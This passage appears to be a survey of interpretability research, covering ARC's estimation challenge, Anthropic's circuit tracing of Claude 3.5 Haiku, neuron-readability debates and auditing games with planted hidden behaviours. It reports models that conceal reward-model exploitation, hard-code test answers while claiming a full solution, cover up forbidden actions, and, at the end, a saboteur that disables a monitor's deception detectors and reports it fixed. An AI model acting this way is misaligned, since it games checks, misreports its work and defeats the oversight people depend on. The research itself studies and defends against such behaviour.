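ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd then offered prizes for better estimates of how random networks behave. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed amount of computation. Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and several leading entries ran each network on about 66,000 carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones. These entries also saved computation by skipping neurons that rarely or never switched on, so they made some use of the network's internals.

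*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is one contestant's survey of the published methods, done with the help of a language model. It reports that a new mechanistic method had 77% less error than one of ARC's, but still about eight times as much as a leading sampling design on the same networks. Another entrant proved that, for an idealised infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of about 66,000 inputs could be noticeably better. To improve much on these designs, contestants may have to adapt the inputs to the particular network or find ways to run it with less compute.

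The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give methods like ARC's a better chance. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the final results don't appear to have been published. The Phase 1 result shows how quickly the current methods lose their advantage in deep networks, and most networks of practical interest are deep. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle is only that a good mechanistic method exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

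### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC had also hoped that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling, if only slightly. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is very likely false.

Their measure adds up the squared error at every size of computation. For sampling, the error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A method with a finite total must therefore be strictly better in the long run. The researchers found such methods for several problems, including estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfies a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, which the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean. (To carry the disproof over to the main version of the conjecture, they may need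 a further assumption about which computations are hard.)

The conjecture mattered because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. If strict improvement over sampling had always been possible, ARC could have asked AI systems to search for it directly and hoped that the results would be mechanistic. This plan already had a weakness, because carefully spaced sampling often achieves the same improvement without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues say the counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and they consider it only a small setback for their wider programme. They are more critical of their decision to spend about a person-year on a formal problem that AI systems would probably be able to solve soon.

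### From random weights to trained ones

Training creates the kind of structure that the random-network method leaves out. In a wide random network, the higher cumulants are usually small, so ignoring them does little harm. *Competing with sampling* notes that ignoring them can fail even in a network with two layers of weights if the second layer is chosen freely. ARC's partial results for such networks rely on extra information recorded during training. Random recurrent networks are also unsolved, and the AlgZoo networks above are both recurrent and trained.

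Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. They expect finding the structured part will probably require a record of training. If so, a developer could use the method, but an outside auditor with only the finished weights might not be able to.

A chatbot's inputs are as hard to specify for an estimate as for a proof. Developers know them only through examples, and ARC wants to avoid assuming that those examples are representative. Winer writes that the approach still lacks a way around this problem, as well as a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward.

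### Prediction without understanding

Even if all this worked, it might not help anyone understand the model. Neyman and colleagues expect the explanations to be as large as the networks and possibly as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to compute a number. ARC says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not" interpretability.

An estimate of how often a model will fail is enough for some decisions. A developer who learned that a model would cause a catastrophe once in a million uses could refuse to release it without knowing why it fails. The developer could also train the model to lower the estimate, whereas most human-readable explanations can't currently be used this way.

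But such an estimate would be hard to check. ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify its explanation, because the explanation may have to include facts that arose by chance in training and have no short proof. ARC's proposed guarantee covers the average over many training runs, so the estimate for one model could still be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues could compare their estimates of average outputs with about 17 billion samples per network. But that many samples would probably contain no example of a failure that happens once in a trillion inputs, so developers would have to trust the method based on its record with more common events.

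## From toy tasks to language models

Researchers have explained networks best when each network had one narrow task, such as modular addition, which has an exact formula. Nobody can write down exactly what a language model should do, because it isn't limited to one narrow task and no formula gives the right output for tasks such as summarizing a letter. Researchers therefore have to guess which procedure to look for, as well as where in the network it might be.

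Researchers also cannot test a language model on every possible input. They usually label a feature by reading a sample of the passages in which it is active. Many mechanisms are also active at once, since the next word of a sentence depends on its grammar, subject, tone and language, and several mechanisms may make the same word more likely for different reasons. Every explanation therefore leaves something unexplained. This was also true of the addition network, but testing every sum could show that the unexplained part did no harm.

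The last difference is labour. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind one response, even when the prompt had only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

### Tracing a circuit in Claude

Anthropic's circuit tracing is the best-known attempt to find mechanisms in a commercial model without first guessing what they are. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024.

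The first step is to replace the model's neurons with something easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the output of each MLP layer using features that are mostly inactive. A transcoder can replace a layer because it predicts the layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at a single point in the model. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

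Replacing the original model's neurons with the transcoder produces what is called the replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. The team compared the two on an 18-layer test model, using prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but gave it a probability below 80%. The best replacement model predicted the same token on half of these prompts.

For any single prompt, the researchers then make the copy match the original by adding an error term wherever their activations differ and fixing the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same logits on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work alike.

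With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

input to a feature = sum over earlier sources of (source's activation × connecting weight)

As an invented example, suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 2 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. Half of its input comes from "Texas". An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the less important parts. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the features and other sources, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers group similar features by hand and label the groups.

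The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by intervening on that model. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skips Texas. When the team suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku and activated "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as swapping the names in the Mary and John task.

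### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" has several parallel paths. In the one that finds the last digit, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which favours answers ending in 5. The other paths estimate the size of the sum, some more precisely than others, and lead to features for sums near 92. Neither kind of path is enough alone, but together they can determine the sum, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate were 88 to 97, for example, the answer could only be 95.

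The model needs features for pairs of digits because a single neuron can't detect a sum. A neuron adds up its inputs, so for any neuron

total for (1, 4) + total for (2, 3) = total for (1, 3) + total for (2, 4)

A neuron that detects "the sum is 5" must have a high total for both pairs on the left. At least one total on the right must then be high too, so the neuron also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. The same limit applies to the transcoder's features. The model avoids this limit by detecting particular pairs first and combining them in a later layer.

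Interventions on Haiku mostly supported the graph. Suppressing "ends in 6" left the size estimate largely intact but changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such figures.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of this procedure. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a model how it reached an answer.

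Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the same ability differently. They studied how language models represent numbers and found something like the Clock algorithm, with cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are largely compatible, since a cycle of 10 tracks the last digit. But some important features in their graphs, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't correspond to any cycle.

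Addition is also an unusually easy case. The team could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the plots showed that they had mislabelled several features when working only from passages of text. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one fits 37 + 58. Nobody can make such a plot for the many features related to refusing a request, and the researchers expect worse errors there.

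### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed, because the graph then can't show why the model attends where it does. For example, when given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picks option B. The graph traces the answer to a feature active on the text just after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right.

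Other failures come from the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for password-stealing malware, and it refused. They couldn't trace what had led to the refusal, because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and did badly on this odd prompt. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because people who attack models often use odd prompts.

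A feature's absence is also hard to interpret. In about half of the rhyming couplets they studied, the team found features for the rhyming word, such as "rabbit", already active before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing these features changed how the line ended, which is good evidence that the model had planned the ending. In the other couplets, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

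The graphs predict some interventions better than others. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The corrected copy and the original responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Friedman and colleagues had found that simplified models can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on other data. Here, changing an activation makes the copy diverge from the original even on the same prompt.

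### What a dictionary of features leaves out

The error terms would matter less if they contained nothing important. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this for sparse autoencoders in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by trying to detect harmful intent in chatbot requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A feature that means "harmful request" ought to do this well, because it should depend on a request's meaning rather than on quirks of the examples.

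An ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation at one layer, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe limited to the best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar requests, but was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half that gap.

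The team then trained a probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations, and it also did worse on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that the task needed, so choosing better features would not have been enough. The features did help the researchers spot misleading patterns in their data. After these results, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

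The comparison covers one task. The probe performed best, but it explains very little because it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Still, an auditor who needs to detect harmful requests should probably start with the probe.

### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI instead tried to train models that are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

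One circuit closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark, single or double. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another has opposite signs for single and double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. A person can trace the whole calculation through the individual weights.

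Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares such circuits with the one for Mary and John in GPT-2, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each and leaves the neurons unexplained. A sparse model can do a task of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the circuit fully in a day. The test is also somewhat stricter, because the researchers replace every activation outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged only over similar sentences.

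Gao acknowledges that the two circuits come from different models, which makes the comparison awkward. The 2025 paper makes a fairer comparison between sparse and ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

In a model of a given size, making more weights zero gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. A larger sparse model can recover some of the loss, but the researchers estimate that it needs 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. No company would run its main product on such a model. The researchers had early results from linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to explain part of the ordinary model, and Gao considers this a plausible route for narrow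 kinds of input.

Gao's team also reports that neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits it isolated.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Cammarata challenged the belief behind both transcoders and sparse training, that ordinary neurons are too tangled to read. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a "pole." From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

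Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons picking up new jobs by association with old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include.

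A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), followed in November. It studied a Qwen model that divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some groups for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations within the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments and wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

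A harder test was to ablate a neuron and replace its activations with ones a model had simulated from the neuron's description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from the ablation. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions generalise to new inputs to some extent.

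In the same month, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic returned to studying neurons. They found that neurons seldom add two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were spread across many neurons but still readable. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tries out neurons as tools for safety work.

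Critics mostly doubted that this changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, reports three reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier, though he argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability has already improved AI systems. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

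Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose main function someone can name. Hilton's is a rough judgement of how much of the model's computation anyone can explain, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that.

Two further objections concern the evidence. The first is about size. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the 2.9% limit on extra loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number:

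| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The same study points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it runs on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 8%.

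The second objection is about the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an account of neurons is most useful if it holds in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Anthropic's transcoder had failed on the scrambled malware request because the text was similarly unfamiliar.

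### What readable parts would settle

If the neurons are readable, researchers can study them directly and avoid the error that a transcoder introduces. A transcoder is an imperfect copy, so its explanations always include an error term that nobody can read. A full list of neurons leaves nothing out, since they are part of the model itself. Work with neurons is also easier to repeat, because anyone with the weights can examine the same neuron without first training a dictionary. Arora and colleagues took this approach and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

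Weak activations and imprecise descriptions would still leave some of the model's computation unexplained. A 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could include a large effect on a few rare prompts, and those are often the prompts that matter for safety. The largest Gemma model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token. If 3% of those were unreadable, that would still be more than 8,000 neurons per token.

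A more basic problem is that knowing what each part responds to doesn't tell us what the parts do together. ARC could say what five neurons in a 16-neuron network compute but couldn't calculate the network's accuracy. Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

The same applies to goals. Suppose a coding assistant has a perfectly readable neuron for "this will pass the tests". We would expect one in an assistant that aims to write correct programs and predicts whether they will be accepted, and also in one that aims only to pass. To distinguish them, we would have to find out which choices depend on that neuron when the correct program differs from the one that passes. A clear label makes this experiment much easier to design, but does not remove the need for it.

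### Full understanding or practical results

The field's leading groups disagree about what to do next. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, argues for trying to understand networks completely. Gao's first reason is that understanding helps to distinguish between explanations of a model's behavior that look alike from outside, such as that it is scheming or that it is not. Gao compares this to debugging a program, where a programmer can add print statements and learn a little from each run, or use a debugger and discover several wrong assumptions at once.

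The second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from present ones. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of noticing when a new design will break it. Gao also thinks that progress is easy to measure, because every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available. Sparse training may never scale to the largest models, but Gao thinks that researchers would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2 by fully understanding GPT-1. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible.

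One reply to the essay argues that a person can't hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure anywhere else that could change the answer. The reply adds that this is also hard in practice because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer, both of which occur in GPT-2's Mary and John circuit.

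Google DeepMind's team had already changed course. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead and that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team wants to check its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for those problems. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. The probe that beat the sparse autoencoder is a good reason to follow this advice.

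Another commenter on Gao's essay argues that the practical approach has a limit. Once researchers can detect a signal of bad behaviour, developers will be tempted to train models until the signal disappears, which rewards a model for hiding the behaviour as well as for stopping it. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead. This helps only if researchers reach full understanding in time, which the commenter thinks is plausible, partly because AI systems may do much of the research.

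The argument therefore depends on timing.

Timing was also central to Anthropic's decision in December 2026 to move Lindsey's team towards work that can help within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators needed to know why. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team still does basic research, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's activations into text have progressed faster. Anthropic already uses such tools in some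 of its monitors.

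## Searching for planted behaviours whose truth is known

A tool that translates activations into text helps an auditor only if it leads to something true about the model, and nobody has a set of known answers to check its findings against for a model like Claude. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a secret behaviour in a language model. In an auditing game, they ask auditors who don't know the secret to find it. If auditors find it more often with a tool than without, the tool helps, at least for secrets of that kind. Researchers usually plant the behaviour by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples.

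### A hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to give answers that exploit biases in reward models, and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges, and their biases lead them to score some kinds of answer too highly. Exploiting these biases is a substitute goal, like passing the tests instead of writing a correct program.

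*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' success to inspecting which features were active. *AuditBench* later introduced a much larger set of targets.

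People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Because agents tended to stick to their early ideas, the team ran many in parallel and combined their findings. This raised the figure to 42%. Both figures may be too high, since the team also used this game to develop the agent.

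Anthropic found that both interpretability and the training-data search were key to winning. An outside auditor often can't search the training data. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can succeed at a game of this type without that data if they have natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text.

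### AuditBench

A game with one target gives little evidence about which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 targets by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting each one and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another resembles the coding assistant that aims only to pass tests. When a programming problem is impossible, this model writes the expected test answers into the code and presents it as a complete solution.

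The main targets were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The team planted the behaviour in half of them by training on 3,000 conversations in which another model acted it out, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other half, the team used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and training on these descriptions was enough to make the model adopt it.

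After this training, many models confessed when asked. The team therefore had an automated interrogator extract confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and had another model rewrite them to remove anything revealing. Half of the targets learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The others also received the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and confessed less often.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The team tried 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs for each target and set, or 11,648 investigations in all. The auditor could always chat with the target. Some overall results were:

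| Tools added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. In text completion, the target continues a piece of plain text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the target's reply. All three can work despite training against confession, which mostly affects how the model talks about itself as an assistant. In 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one (both trained only on rewritten answers), user sampling exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The model invented users who said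 they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then checked how the model treated people from different companies.

### Where white-box tools helped

Five of the tool sets used the model's activations. Two were forms of steering, one towards honesty and the other towards the way the model responds when prefilled with the start of a confession. The others were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the model into logits as if they came from the last layer, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Averaged over all five, their effect depended on how the team had trained the target:

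| Training of the target | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Documents, then rewritten answers | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts, then rewritten answers | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Documents, then rewritten answers and rejected confessions | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts, then rewritten answers and rejected confessions | Down 3.8 points |

The last group was the hardest for every kind of tool. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on it, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. Activation oracles and the confession steering were the best white-box tools, each beating chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any group.

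Sparse autoencoders did help with one document-trained model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box tools. The team had tuned its tools on 12 models, including this one. Six of the 12 were among the 14 models in the only group where white-box tools helped on average. Tuning may explain part of that gain but not all of it, because the other six were in the transcript-trained group, which showed no gain.

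The percentages also make the comparison between black-box and white-box tools look more even than it was. The automated black-box tools could generate up to 100 new prompts at a time, following a hint from the auditor, whereas the autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools took no instructions and always returned results for the same 50 general prompts. A behaviour that needs a particular trigger may leave little trace in the activations on such prompts, which may be why no white-box tool exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers. AuditBench therefore shows that these white-box tools, as built, were less useful to this auditor, but not that activations contain less information than outputs.

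### Finding evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the auditor's results, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. The clearest example was text completion. When the auditor had to write the opening texts itself, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone, and in two thirds of runs it never used the tool. Text completion became the best tool in the study when another model wrote the texts automatically, even though access to the target was the same.

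The auditor also misread evidence. For the model that writes test answers into its code, the autoencoder returned features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These are a strong clue to anyone who already knows the answer, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

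Some tools misled the auditor with false leads. Honesty steering often made the target admit to misconduct it had not been trained to commit, and the auditor spent its time investigating these admissions. When the auditor had Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as a self-preservation motive. But Petri helped with behaviours that take several turns to appear. In 41 of 64 runs with its summaries, up from 17, the auditor detected the planted tendency to defer to mistaken users.

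A better auditor would probably learn more from the same tools, and Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool presents its evidence may matter less as agents improve. So the low score for sparse autoencoders partly reflects the limited ability of the agent that read their output.

### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. A fine-tuned model normally has the same neurons as its base, so the auditor can compare the two one neuron at a time. Shone and Dunlap did this in November 2026 with three types of planted behaviour. The first was the backdoor, in which a trigger in the prompt switches on a hidden behaviour. The second was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The third was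 subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs through signals that aren't visible in the text.

Shone and Dunlap identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. If so, a description of a neuron in the base model remains useful after fine-tuning. They used the comparison to build methods for finding the behaviour from the weights, and they report that examining neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

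Shone and Dunlap also applied the comparison to models that other researchers had published, which were trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity and had not been planted as a test. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some do so through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. A developer who relied on the models' lower test scores would have thought the knowledge was gone.

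*Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning, without needing its activations, and looks for tokens that have become more likely. It found tokens related to the training objective even when the relevant examples were hidden among ordinary-looking data.

Auditing is harder without the base model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems could run a single model and examine its weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 backdoored models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. The backdoors were edits to a few neurons in the last MLP layer, a much more concentrated change than training usually makes. In another experiment, a leading language model had to use only the weights of two small fine-tuned models to identify the sycophantic one, and it failed in all four attempts.

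Szablewski and colleagues likewise found that their strongest results generally needed a reference model for comparison. A company can keep copies of a model from every stage of training, but a behaviour that emerged gradually may have no natural reference model, because the copy from before the last stage might already have the behaviour.

### How much the planting method matters

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject may leave traces in a model's activations that ordinary training doesn't. In many models with planted behaviours, the average difference in activations from the base model is enough to reveal the behaviour, even on unrelated text. Szablewski and colleagues tested whether such results depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning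 submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that different versions showed it about equally often.

The most realistic versions used OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The team repeated one stage of its original training with some of the data altered to fit the quirk, instead of adding the quirk afterwards. They also made 96 "distilled" models, each by training a fresh model of a different design on conversations written by a model that already had the quirk or was instructed to show it.

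Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models, 16.3% on models distilled from a directly trained one, and 10.8% on those that had acquired the quirk during the repeated stage. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the added training texts have an unnatural style, which makes the quirk easier to detect. A distilled model learns from its teacher's ordinary replies, so it may not pick up that style.

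No planting method was consistently the easiest to detect, because the rankings changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data, which should make the training less narrow, lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Since these were models of about a billion parameters with trivial quirks, the exact figures probably won't carry over to a model such as Claude. But if changing the training recipe can make the same quirk several times harder to find, success on one recipe is weak evidence that a tool would find a behaviour nobody planted. Szablewski and colleagues reasonably expect behaviours from earlier stages of training to be harder still to find, though they haven't tested this.

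A planted behaviour can also be too weak to make a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B itself. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a model should keep its general abilities after a behaviour is planted, since a damaged model is a poor stand-in for a capable one. According to that paper, Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the target behaviour, but not whether it kept its general chat ability.

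### When some of the models are innocent

Every AuditBench target has a secret, and the auditor knows it. With ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, the score measures how often the auditor finds a real behaviour and leaves out how often it would accuse a normal model. For a real audit, both rates matter:

share of accusations that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of models that have the bad behaviour, d is the chance of detecting it in a model that has it, and f is the chance of wrongly accusing a model that doesn't. Suppose d is 60% and f is 10% (invented numbers). Then 86% of accusations are right if half the models have the behaviour, but only 6% are right if one in 100 does.

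In January 2026, Anthropic ran a more realistic game that included innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, using records of real work inside the company. Two other versions did not get this training. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the functions that detect deception and self-preservation return nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

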